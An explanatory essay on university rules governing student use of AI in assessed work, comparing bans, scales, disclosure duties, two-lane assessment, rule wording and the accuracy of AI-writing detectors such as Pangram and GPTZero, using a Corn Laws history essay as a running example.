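Some Chinese universities check theses with AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, and limit the percentage of a thesis that may be flagged. In 2025 Sichuan University set the limit for undergraduate theses at 20% in the humanities and 15% in science, engineering and medicine. A university that receives thousands of theses can apply a numerical limit quickly, and the limit is the same for every student in a field.

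But a 15% ceiling measures only wording, not where the ideas came from. On a 1,500-word essay, it allows 225 words. The history student could include a 150-word paragraph in which a chatbot weighs the causes of repeal, but she could exceed the limit by having AI translate 400 words she wrote in Spanish. It is also unclear whether the 15% is an allowance for AI text or a margin for the detector's mistakes. A student who wrote every word herself needs that margin in case the detector wrongly flags her work, but a classmate can use it to include chatbot text.

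Chinese students complained in 2025 that AI detectors flagged their own writing. Chinese newspapers reported that one detector had attributed about 63% of Zhu Ziqing's 1927 essay *Moonlight over the Lotus Pond* to AI. Many students paid for services that promised to lower their AI scores, or asked another AI tool to rewrite the flagged passages. A student who did this might submit more AI text than she started with and still pass the check. Even students who wrote their own work had a reason to make clear sentences clumsier, to avoid being flagged.

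### A duty to disclose

A disclosure rule allows some uses of AI if the writer reports them. The history student might declare, "I wrote three paragraphs in Spanish, translated them with DeepL and checked the meaning. I used ChatGPT to suggest an outline." The tutor can see from this that DeepL supplied some of the wording in those paragraphs, and that she should ask where the argument came from.

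Disclosure is common even where it isn't the main rule. Ansari classed 17 of the 55 documents as centred on disclosure in their general approach, although only three made it their default stance. One reason is that a declaration can accompany any other kind of rule. *Structuring Transparency* separates the teacher's decision about what a task permits from the student's account of what they did, and proposes declaration forms for different kinds of task. A history form could cover sources and argument, and a programming form could cover code and debugging.

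A declaration doesn't tell the tutor how to mark the work. If the student was allowed to use AI for the outline, deducting marks because she declared it would be unfair, but the tutor still doesn't know whether she can construct an argument. The guide to the AI Assessment Scale warns teachers against letting permitted use "quietly become a grading penalty". It cites an experiment by Mandel and Imas in which people valued physical artworks less once they heard that AI was involved. The experiment didn't involve grading, but a student who suspects her tutor would react the same way has a reason not to declare her AI use. Ansari also found limited evidence that many students don't complete the declarations their universities require.

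### The University of Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has largely given up on rules for intermediate amounts of AI use. It divides assessments into two lanes, secure and open. In secure assessments, such as supervised exams and orals, staff control whether students can use AI. In open assessments, students may use it, and staff advise them on using it well instead of trying to forbid particular uses.

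The Corn Laws essay would go in the open lane. The student could use AI to translate, give feedback or even write a full draft. Later she might spend 15 minutes explaining to her tutor why she thinks Peel changed his mind before the famine and which evidence counts against that view. The tutor would no longer have to guess from the essay how she wrote it.

The lanes need sensible weights. Suppose the essay counts for 60% of the course and the conversation for 40%. A student who gets 70 for an essay she barely read and 30 for the conversation ends up with 54, above a pass mark of 40. To prevent this, the university could require students to pass the secure part separately, or make sure that each important ability is tested in a secure assessment somewhere in the degree.

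Supervision can change results a great deal. Ansari describes a compulsory undergraduate course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one in 2025. The failure rate, which had been between 2% and 6% from 2021 to 2024, rose to 18.4%. The content, grading and examiner stayed the same, but the researchers reported only an association because other things had changed too. Failure rates were already low before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Some students probably find it harder to work in an exam room.

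Secure assessments also take time. With 100 students, 15-minute conversations take 25 hours, before any training or second marking. Ansari notes that oral checks can disadvantage non-native speakers and students who need special arrangements. The history student might explain Peel's motives less fluently aloud than in the essay, so her tutor would have to mark the reasoning and ignore the hesitation. Even in a secure room, a student can now wear glasses with an AI assistant in them. And an exam can't easily show whether someone can sustain an argument over weeks of research, which is one reason history courses set essays.

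### The "Talk is cheap" debate

*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) argues that most AI rules for assessment are flawed because they only tell students what to do. It calls such changes "discursive" and distinguishes them from "structural" changes, which alter the task itself. Discursive changes succeed only through "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", according to the definition quoted by Duke Kunshan University. Writing "No AI outlines" on an assignment sheet is a discursive change, while having students plan the essay in a supervised room is a structural one that works even if a student has never read the rule.

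Traffic lights are one of the paper's main examples. Drivers stop at a red light partly because cameras and police may catch them otherwise. A red label on an assignment is not enforced in this way, but the familiar colours suggest that it is. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion", in which staff believe they have secured an assessment when they have only described how they would like students to behave. An external examiner who sees "Level 1: No AI" on the cover might trust the mark more than she should.

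They want universities to focus on changing tasks. Academica's *Assessment must be redesigned, not just regulated, in the age of AI* gives two of their examples, in-class writing and students explaining their process aloud. The argument favours something like the two lanes at Sydney, where Liu works. Open assessments don't restrict AI, so students have no such rule to break.

The scale's developers accept much of this. In *How I use the AI Assessment Scale*, Furze (2025) replied that the scale was never meant to secure an assessment, and that from Level 2 upwards, allowing any use of AI effectively allows all of it. The developers see the levels as a way for teachers to redesign tasks and explain them to students. On this view, adding "Level 3" to an old essay question without redesigning the task misuses the scale. Version 2.1 reflects the same position by specifying controlled conditions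 at Level 1.

This answers criticism of the scale's design better than criticism of its use. Stirling still describes the scale to staff and students as running from "no use permitted" to "AI-generated output expected", which reads like a list of permissions. In *Beyond Scales*, Furze (2026) borrows Dylan Wiliam's phrase "lethal mutations" for what happens when good ideas lose their coherence as they spread, and concedes that better design couldn't have prevented some of them. People are likely to treat a five-step scale with "No AI" at one end as a dial. In a newsletter also called *Beyond Scales*, Furze grants that no simple framework can cover all the complexity.

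Carrigan (2026) defends rules that only tell students what to do, arguing that students and staff can talk more openly about AI once a university has stated what it expects, and that shared norms can grow out of those conversations. Clear expectations also allow more precise misconduct procedures. If a tutor has written "no AI outlines" and a student admits to using one, both at least know which rule is at issue. Corbin and colleagues worry that working on such rules takes time away from redesigning assessments. Carrigan replies that a university is still better off with these rules than with none.

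Carrigan is probably right about students who want to follow the rules, since they can't comply with an expectation nobody has told them about. But Corbin and colleagues are right about what the mark can show. If a tutor can't tell who complied, she shouldn't use the mark to report that a student can argue unaided, however clearly she worded the instruction.

### What each form needs

| Form of rule | What teachers have to do | What students have to do | Evidence it relies on |
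|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Write very little, then decide what counts as AI | Avoid AI even inside ordinary software | Filters or supervision; at home, almost none |
| Permission-gated rule | Decide for each assignment and answer questions | Check every assignment, and ask when it is silent | A record of what the teacher allowed, and some sign of what the student used |
| Scale of levels | Redesign the task to suit the level | Learn the levels and often document their work | Supervision at Level 1; elsewhere mainly plans and notes, which a student can invent |
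| Traffic lights | Sort the uses and settle the amber ones | Decide which colour applies | Some sign of a red use |
| Numerical ceiling | Run the software and hear complaints | Keep the score below the limit | A detector's estimate |
| Disclosure-based rule | Read declarations and decide how they affect marks | Keep track of their AI use and report it honestly | The student's own account, perhaps with drafts or chat records |
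| Two lanes | Supervise enough work to cover the important abilities | Show those abilities in person | What the student does under supervision |

A tutor who can spare 25 hours to talk with 100 students can leave the Corn Laws essay open to AI help and ask only for a short declaration. If she can't, she might have students write one page of argument by hand in a seminar they already attend, and compare it with the essay. If she has no supervised time at all, she can still allow language help, ask students to work out their own arguments and have them declare what they used. Honest students will then know what she wants, but she should give the essay less weight in the final grade.

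## Wording the rule so that like cases get like answers

Suppose the tutor has decided to allow language help on the Corn Laws essay but to have students work out their own arguments. She still has to write the rule so that students, other markers and perhaps a misconduct panel all read it the same way. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University in Australia tested whether university rules are that clear. For *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal wrote 15 short descriptions of what a student did with AI and looked up how the published rules of 20 Australian universities treated each one.

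### Fifteen cases at 20 universities

Twelve of the cases combine four kinds of AI help with three ways of reporting it. The student gets an outline from AI, has AI rewrite her language, keeps one AI-drafted paragraph or starts from a long AI draft. She then declares the help, leaves it out or lies about it. In the other three cases, a student finds sources with AI and checks them, submits references that AI made up, or declares an AI outline for an assignment that expressly bans AI.

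This gave 300 results, based on 138 documents that Poudyal collected over two days in July 2026. The rules clearly prohibited what the student did in 120 results (40.0%). Another 97 (32.3%) were potential breaches, where a rule might apply but its scope was unclear. Only 27 (9.0%) were permitted with conditions, and in 56 (18.7%) the documents contained no usable answer. None was clearly permitted, but that label required permission without conditions, and even permissive universities usually ask students to acknowledge using AI.

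These are the results for seven of the cases:

| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got an outline and declared it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Had her language rewritten and declared it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Kept one AI paragraph and declared it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Started from a long AI draft and declared it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
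| Found sources with AI and checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Submitted made-up references | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Declared an outline where the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Poudyal measured how far the universities disagreed on each case with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every university falls in the same group and 1 if they spread evenly over all five:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln 5

Here *p* is the share of universities in each group. For declared rewriting, the shares are 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, so the sum is 1.2899. Dividing by ln 5 (1.6094) gives 0.801. Declared rewriting and the declared AI paragraph tied for the highest score in the study. The source search scored only 0.381, because 16 of the 20 universities had no answer to it. A low score can therefore mean that universities share a gap in their rules.

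The result was unanimous partly because of how the case was set up, since a university only had to treat the teacher's instruction as binding. But that instruction was a single sentence on the assignment sheet, and it settled the question everywhere. When the assignment didn't mention AI, 11 universities had no answer for the same outline, and only one clearly prohibited it.

Universities were much clearer about text that stays in the essay than about help with the process alone. Nine had an answer for declared rewriting but none for a declared outline, because older rules on authorship and editing cover the essay's wording. Few universities had written anything about where a plan came from. For the history essay, they should be clearer about the outline, which matters more than the wording.

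Declaring AI use often made little difference. When the student didn't declare it, the answer became stricter at four universities for rewriting, four for the paragraph and three for the long draft. For the long draft, the answer was the same at 18 of the 20 universities whether the student lied about using AI or just didn't mention it. Many universities already prohibited such a draft, so their answer couldn't become stricter.

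The exact percentages deserve some caution. Poudyal did the main coding with Claude Code, an AI agent that searched the documents and proposed classifications. Poudyal then reviewed the 201 results that seemed doubtful. A second person, working without AI, classified 75 of the 300 and agreed with Poudyal on 43, or 57.3%. The two coders would have agreed on about 29.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.573 − 0.294) ÷ (1 − 0.294) = 0.395, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

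In ten of the 32 disagreements, Poudyal found no answer and the second coder found conditional permission, so the true share of cases without an answer may be lower than 18.7%. In another 11, the second coder saw a clear prohibition where Poudyal saw only a potential breach. If two people with a codebook differ this often, a student reading the rules alone will probably struggle, though some of the disagreement may come from the codebook itself. Poudyal also chose the universities for variety and studied only their documents, so the results can't show how any university would treat a real student.

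### What silence means

The difference between two of the universities shows how much a default matters. The binding rules at Curtin University in Perth and RMIT in Melbourne didn't mention AI for any of the 15 cases, so students had to rely on guidance. That guidance left one case unanswered at Curtin and ten at RMIT.

Curtin University's *How to navigate Gen AI tools at Curtin* tells students to get permission before they use AI to brainstorm, outline, get feedback or make a sentence clearer, so these uses are banned by default. RMIT's *Using AI in learning and assessments* sends students to the assessment brief, the course website and the course guide, and then to the coordinator if the rules are still unclear. An RMIT student whose coordinator doesn't reply before the deadline has no default to follow.

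Students can misread even a clear default. At Brandeis University in Massachusetts, they may not use AI without the instructor's written permission, which can come in the syllabus or the assignment instructions (Brandeis University, *Section 4. Maintenance of Academic Integrity*). In September 2026 the student newspaper asked 31 students, a tiny sample, about a professor who had not given permission. According to The Justice's *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026), only 42% knew that this ruled out AI, and 68% thought they could use it to find sources to read and cite. The survey also found that 71% knew the university had an AI policy but had not read it. A tutor should therefore repeat the default on the assignment sheet, which students have to read anyway.

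Since September 1, 2026, the University of British Columbia in Canada has required every syllabus for a credit course to include a statement that "clarifies how the use of GenAI is permitted or not permitted", as its *Content and Distribution of Course Syllabi* puts it. Only graduate thesis courses are exempt. The University of Minnesota introduced a similar requirement in July, according to its *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*. At both universities, instructors can choose whether to allow AI.

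UBC's *Teaching & Learning Guidelines* bar students from using AI in assessed work unless their instructor, supervisor or programme expressly permits it. When the syllabus doesn't cover AI, UBC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Academic Integrity* tells students to ask for clarification and permission. University regulations prevail over a syllabus that conflicts with them. An instructor who materially changes the syllabus after the last day to drop the course without a mark on the transcript must explain the change to the class and issue a dated new version.

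Instructors can satisfy the requirement with a sentence that settles very little. One sample in UBC Okanagan's *Syllabus statements on GenAI usage* (2026) bans using AI "to complete or substantially generate submitted work" and adds that other uses "may be appropriate where identified". A student who used AI to outline her paper could reasonably think she had not used it to generate submitted work. UBC Okanagan does tell instructors to adapt the samples and put more specific guidance in each assignment, so the clarity of the rule depends largely on whether they do.

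### Naming the kind of help

Some universities try to separate AI from older software. Robert Morris University (2026) exempts "standard, non-generative spell-checkers" and traditional search engines from its restrictions, but a student may be unable to tell whether the correction button in her word processor is generative. Monash University Malaysia has examiners list the types of AI tool that students can't use. Its *Academic integrity* gives text generators, image generators and translators as examples, but one chatbot can be all three.

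A rule that describes the kind of help allowed holds up better than one that names a product. The Athenaeum of Ohio's 2024 *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written for a seminary, lets students use AI for "specific editing suggestions" but not to rephrase whole sentences or paragraphs. Students can apply that rule to any program, including one released next year. Naming a product works mainly where the university controls it. Curtin gives students a version of Grammarly with the generative features switched off, so "you may use Curtin's Grammarly" has a fairly stable meaning.

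The rule also has to cover what the student does with the output. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 American undergraduates who used AI for writing assignments. One thought it was fine to paste in AI text because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. The instructor presumably didn't intend this, and the syllabus could have ruled it out by saying, "You may ask AI for ideas, but write every sentence yourself."

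Students have asked for examples. Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026), in *Participatory, not Punitive*, ran workshops in which graduate design students in Maryland wrote ten recommendations on AI. The first was that instructors should give concrete examples of acceptable and unacceptable use for each assignment. The second, to limit AI to 50% of the work on any assignment, was less helpful because a student could measure that in words, hours or ideas and get three different answers.

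### Whether a declaration gives permission

A rule can require students to declare AI use without specifying whether they may use it. UBC's *Syllabus Statement on AI* includes an example from the education faculty that begins "If you make use of generative artificial intelligence tools" and requires students to mark and cite the generated material or face a misconduct report. Many students would take this as permission. But by default, UBC students need express permission to use AI, so a stricter reader could argue that the sentence only covers students who already have it.

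The University of Melbourne recommends a standard statement for all subjects in which students acknowledge editing and translation tools "if permitted". This at least separates whether a tool must be acknowledged from whether it is allowed, but a student still has to look elsewhere to find out whether she may translate her paragraphs.

The University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* states that using AI in an unsupervised assessment is not a breach as long as the student acknowledges it. The university's *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly* adds that students must acknowledge translation and paraphrasing tools, but not software that only corrects basic spelling and grammar. Each course outline has a "Use of AI" column with a few fixed labels, so students don't have to interpret new wording in every course.

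### Accusing students or giving them responsibility

Two rules that are equally clear may still affect students differently. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 documents from 101 American universities and found nine rules that kept recurring:

| Rule | Universities with it |
|---|---|
| Check with your instructor before using AI | 101 |
| You are accountable for errors, bias or unethical content from AI | 98 |
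| Disclose AI-made work | 96 |
| Submit only your own work | 93 |
| Keep confidential information out of AI tools | 92 |
| Do not generate content with AI | 91 |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 |
| Unacceptable use brings academic penalties | 87 |
| Passing off AI content as your own is dishonest | 77 |

AI agents did most of the sorting, and a researcher who checked 342 of their labels confirmed 331. Nobody checked systematically for passages the agents had missed, so some of the counts may be too low. The typical university had six documents from four offices, so a student may need to combine several to learn what she is allowed to do.

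The researchers then interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers, who each picked three or four of the rules to discuss. The rule about "passing off" AI content made some students want to hide their AI use. One said, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself," and expected teachers to see anyone who disclosed AI use as lazy and mark them down. Even the mild instruction to check with the instructor put off another student, who feared being refused while classmates kept using AI.

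Students reacted better to the rule that made them accountable for AI's mistakes. They largely accepted it, and several said they already checked AI's answers. One teacher thought the rule encouraged students to use AI wisely, and described some who came to office hours after an AI answer misled them. Another student recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made acknowledging it an ordinary part of the work.

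Forty interviews can show that students sometimes react this way and suggest why, but they can't show how many would hide their AI use under each wording. The rules also differ in substance. A rule about accuracy requires students to check facts, while a rule about passing off work concerns authorship, and the instructor who asked for citations had also allowed AI. A better test would give two groups of students the same permissions in different words and compare how many declared their AI use.

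A tutor can still act on the finding with little effort. She can put responsibility first and threaten a penalty only for a false declaration. RMIT's guidance includes the sentence "asking about AI use is not an admission of guilt", which might have reassured the student who was afraid to ask. If she answers questions in a message to the whole class, nobody gets a private exemption. This would also save her time, since one teacher in the study by Mehreen and colleagues thought individual approvals impractical with 200 students.

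### Mending a vague rule

The following rule is invented, but its phrases are common in real ones:

> All work must be your own. You may use AI to support your learning, but not to substantially generate your work. Acknowledge any AI you use.

The tutor can test the rule by adapting five of Poudyal's cases to the Corn Laws essay. In the first, the student gets an AI outline before she has read anything, and declares it. The outline might "support" her learning, but the argument might not be her "own". In the second, AI rephrases most of her sentences, and it isn't clear whether that counts as generating them. In the third, AI writes a 150-word paragraph on what the Corn Laws were, and someone has to decide whether a tenth of an essay is "substantial". The rule is clear only when she hides something, and even then it's unclear whether the help itself was acceptable.

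Poudyal proposes six questions that written rules should answer. They ask what the task allows, what applies if it is silent and who can change that, whether disclosure is separate from permission, what AI contributed, who checks the facts, and which document prevails. A new version for this essay might read:

> This essay tests whether you can build your own argument from evidence. You may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate sentences you have written, to find sources beyond the reading list, and to comment on a complete draft. You may not use it to write any passage, or to suggest or outline your argument before you have a complete draft. For example, you may ask it to make your paragraph on Peel clearer, but not to write one. Any other use is forbidden unless I allow it in a message to the whole class. Questions are welcome and will not count against you. At the end of the essay,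 you must list the AI help you used, apart from spelling and grammar corrections. Listing permitted help will not affect your mark, but listing other help does not make it permitted. If you forget the list, I will ask you for it. A false list may be misconduct. You are responsible for everything you submit, including its meaning after translation and the existence of every source. University rules override this sheet, and this sheet overrides other course materials.

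The five cases now come out like this:

| Case | Vague rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI outline before any reading, declared | Unclear | Forbidden, even though she declared it |
| AI rephrases most of her sentences, declared | Unclear | Allowed |
| One AI paragraph of background, declared | Unclear | Forbidden |
| AI finds sources, which she reads and declares | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| AI rephrases most of her sentences, not declared | Breaks the duty to acknowledge, but the help itself is unclear | Allowed help, but she still owes the tutor a list |

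The new rule is many times longer, and it's stricter than it needs to be about the background paragraph. The tutor could allow AI to write that paragraph, but then she would have to explain where background ends and argument begins, and a flat ban on AI passages is easier to follow.

Feedback is harder to settle. The rule lets the student act on any comment about her complete draft, because by then she has worked out an argument of her own. She doesn't have to decide whether "you could say more about Ireland" was feedback or a suggestion. A student could exploit this by writing a careless draft and asking for comments on it, but the tutor may decide to accept that risk.

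The tutor should also let other people try the rule, because what she meant will influence how she reads it. *Same Rules, Mixed Messages* (2026) found considerable differences in how students, teaching assistants and instructors in computing judged the same possible violations. She could give the sheet and the five cases to a colleague, a teaching assistant and two or three former students, and have each write down their answers separately. If they disagree about the outline, she can rewrite the sentence that covers it before 100 students have to rely on it.

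## Whether a breach can be detected

The tutor's new rule lets the history student use AI to translate her own sentences but not to write a passage for her. To enforce it, the tutor would have to tell which sentences in a finished essay AI translated and which it wrote. Many universities use AI detectors for this. The first came out in January 2023, and dozens now exist, according to the University of Kentucky.

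### How a detector scores a text

Companies usually build a detector by training a neural network on large collections of human and AI writing until it can tell them apart. Some detectors also measure how predictable each word is, because AI text tends to contain fewer surprising words.

Pangram, a leading AI detector, splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It flags any window with a probability above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, according to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference that used Pangram on its submissions. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, but the writer may still have written some of the words in each.

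Suppose Pangram splits the 1,500-word Corn Laws essay into five windows of 300 words, and a chatbot wrote one 150-word paragraph. If the paragraph falls inside one window and Pangram flags that window, the essay scores 20%, although only 10% of the words came from AI. If the paragraph is split evenly across two windows, Pangram may flag neither, in which case the essay scores zero.

Detectors differ in what they report. GPTZero classifies a document as "human", "mixed" or "AI written" and gives a confidence level. A Pangram score of 40% does not mean there is a 40% chance that the student cheated.

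A tutor also can't check an AI detector's score herself. Plagiarism software shows the source of a copied passage, but an AI detector has no source to show, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Turnitin, which many universities already use to look for plagiarism, suggests a minimum of 300 words for its AI detector, so a tutor shouldn't paste in just the one paragraph that bothers her.

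### False flags and missed AI text

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it flags. Raising the score a text must reach to be flagged lowers both. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then compare detectors' sensitivity at that limit. They tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four AI models. When the false positive rate was limited to 0.5%, only Pangram caught nearly all the AI text. It also cost the least per AI passage caught, about half as much as Originality.ai and roughly a third as much as GPTZero.

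Researchers can measure false positives by running a detector on texts written before ChatGPT. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a standard benchmark. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays by applicants to an American master's program, at least five from each.

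| Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 495 passages (Epoch AI) | 0 | 0 |
| 200 benchmark texts (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 0 | 0 |
| 306 abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants in 2020–22 with at least one flagged essay (Isley and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That limit is 0.6% for 495 passages and 1.5% for 200. In the largest of these tests, reported in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran Pangram on 1,000 papers from 2021 and found no AI text in any of them, which puts the limit at 0.3%.

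Less careful tools do much worse. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's human passages, 16 of which were fiction. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, some detectors recognised all the human writing and others recognised none of it, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A university therefore can't use one detector's accuracy figures to justify relying on another.

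Detectors also catch nearly all unaltered AI text. Epoch AI had three leading models write 297 passages from a simple request. Pangram caught them all, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Detectors can also do worse on new models. When She tested a newly released version of ChatGPT, Pangram classed only seven of ten abstracts as fully AI-written, although it caught every abstract from three other recent models. At least 150 tools now exist to disguise AI text, according to Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), and test results vary widely on how well detectors catch the disguised text.

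People are worse than good software at detecting AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions staff to rate up to 100 essays by how likely AI was to have written them. GPTZero had classed half of the essays as AI-written. For a random pair of one AI essay and one human essay, the staff would have rated the AI essay higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the five gave almost every essay the same rating.

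### Second-language writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research* reports that most of the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of essays by American eighth-graders. English learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which make their words more predictable. The finding made many people distrust detectors, but the tools tested are now more than three years old.

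Evidence on the current commercial tools is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken a language test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites a later study in which carefully built detectors showed no bias against second-language writers. But applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many first-year students, so a university should still test a detector on its own students' older essays.

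Free detectors still vary widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used a collection of 135,389 academic manuscripts by second-language writers, each in its original form and as corrected by a human editor, to test 13 publicly available, non-commercial detectors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, one detector flagged nothing and another flagged everything.

Although a human did the editing, it also changed the detectors' results. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. So hiring a proofreader could make a student look more or less guilty, depending on which detector her university uses.

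*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open-source detectors on school essays. All four correctly identified a smaller share of essays by English learners than by other students, with gaps of two to eight percentage points. HEPI's review of the research, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, concludes that no single accuracy figure applies universally and that error rates are highest for students who learned English later.

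A good commercial detector is unlikely to mistake the Corn Laws student's own English for AI writing. The greater risk is that it will flag wording from AI help she was allowed to use, since she translates and rephrases with AI more than her English-speaking classmates do.

### How many flags are wrong

The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector and on how many students used AI. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 20% of the essays, the detector correctly flags 1,600 and wrongly flags 80, so about 95% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 2%, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 98, so about 62% are right.

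| Essays written by AI | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 160 | 10 | 6% |

In general, if *p* is the share of AI-written essays, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

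The same detector's flags are nearly always right in the first row but wrong more than a third of the time in the second. A ban that led most students to stop using AI would therefore make each remaining flag less reliable. The real share of AI-written essays in most courses probably lies between the two rows. In the British poll of December 2025, 12% of students said they had at some time put AI text directly into assessed work. The share of essays containing such text is presumably smaller, and most of those essays would be only partly AI-written.

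NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. A rate that low matters because students hand in many essays. Over a degree with 30 essays, a student who never uses AI has a 26% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1%, and a 3% chance at 0.1%. This assumes that the mistakes are random. If a detector reacts to something in a particular student's style, it may flag her repeatedly, and her tutors could mistake this for a pattern of cheating.

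### Editing and drafting look alike

All of these figures come from comparing human writing with text that AI wrote in full. Under most rules, the limit falls somewhere between the two. Karr and colleagues tested intermediate cases by having an AI model either rewrite an existing abstract to improve its prose or write a new abstract from the article.

| What AI did with 306 papers from 2013–15 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
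|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Rewrote the authors' abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

With 336 newer papers, the detectors flagged even more of the rewrites, 80% and 49%. A class might have 100 students who had AI rewrite their own prose, which was allowed, and 100 who had it write the text, which was not. At the rates in the table, Pangram would flag 64 students who followed the rule and 97 who broke it, so about 40% of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong. The flags would be correct that AI produced the wording, but they wouldn't show whether the student had written the original text, which is what the tutor needed to know.

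The rewriting was closer to line editing than to correcting grammar, because the prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human and required at least some changes. Karr and colleagues used published abstracts and one AI model, so the percentages could be quite different for student essays.

Detecting AI editing may also require a different kind of detector from detecting AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared the style of human texts, AI texts and more than 270,000 AI-edited versions of about 1,000 human texts. AI-written texts used a wider vocabulary than human ones and spread their words more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly wider vocabulary than the originals and spread their words less evenly. Measures of style distinguished edited texts fairly well from AI-written ones but much less well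 from human ones.

Some newer research tools estimate how heavily AI has edited a text. EditLens gives the text a score, and *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate the edits word by word. A reliable tool of this kind would help enforce a rule such as "no rewriting of whole paragraphs", but it couldn't show whether the student had thought of the argument in them.

### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, NeurIPS tried to enforce a line partway between spellcheck and ghostwriting for its position paper track, which publishes arguments about machine learning instead of new experiments. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

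The track's chairs gave two reasons. AI text can be fluent but depart from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to spend time discovering this. It also becomes unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. The chairs accepted that an author could check every line and use AI only to rephrase her own thinking, but a reader of the finished paper can't tell whether she did.

Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. The year before, 8.2% of position papers had scored that high. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. It flagged fewer than half of the text windows in each paper.

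A score of 100% could still come from a paper with a little AI text in every window, so the chairs tried smaller windows. These locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less to go on. The chairs tested the change on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written in full:

| Window | Average score of ten AI-written papers | AI-written papers scoring 90% or more | Real submissions scoring 90% or more |
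|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 42.7% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 | 12.7% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 of 10 | Not reported |

Setting the detector's window to 100 words cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% by more than two-thirds, although the papers hadn't changed. Anyone who sets a limit such as "no more than 15% AI" should therefore specify the detector, its version and its window size.

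Next the chairs checked whether Pangram's flags matched their rule. They took a passage of 100 words from each of ten old FAccT papers and used OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to try 12 cases:

| Status under the rule | Cases |
|---|---|
| Clearly permissible | Proofreading; light copy-editing |
| Borderline | Line editing; reorganising the argument; several rounds of human and AI revision; translation |
| Clearly impermissible | Writing from a one-sentence plan; changing the claims or reasoning; writing a new passage; light human editing of an AI passage |
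| Tests of the detector | Leftover chatbot phrases; AI completing between 5% and 95% of a passage |

Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses but none of the permissible ones, apparently including those that were borderline. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less of the text.

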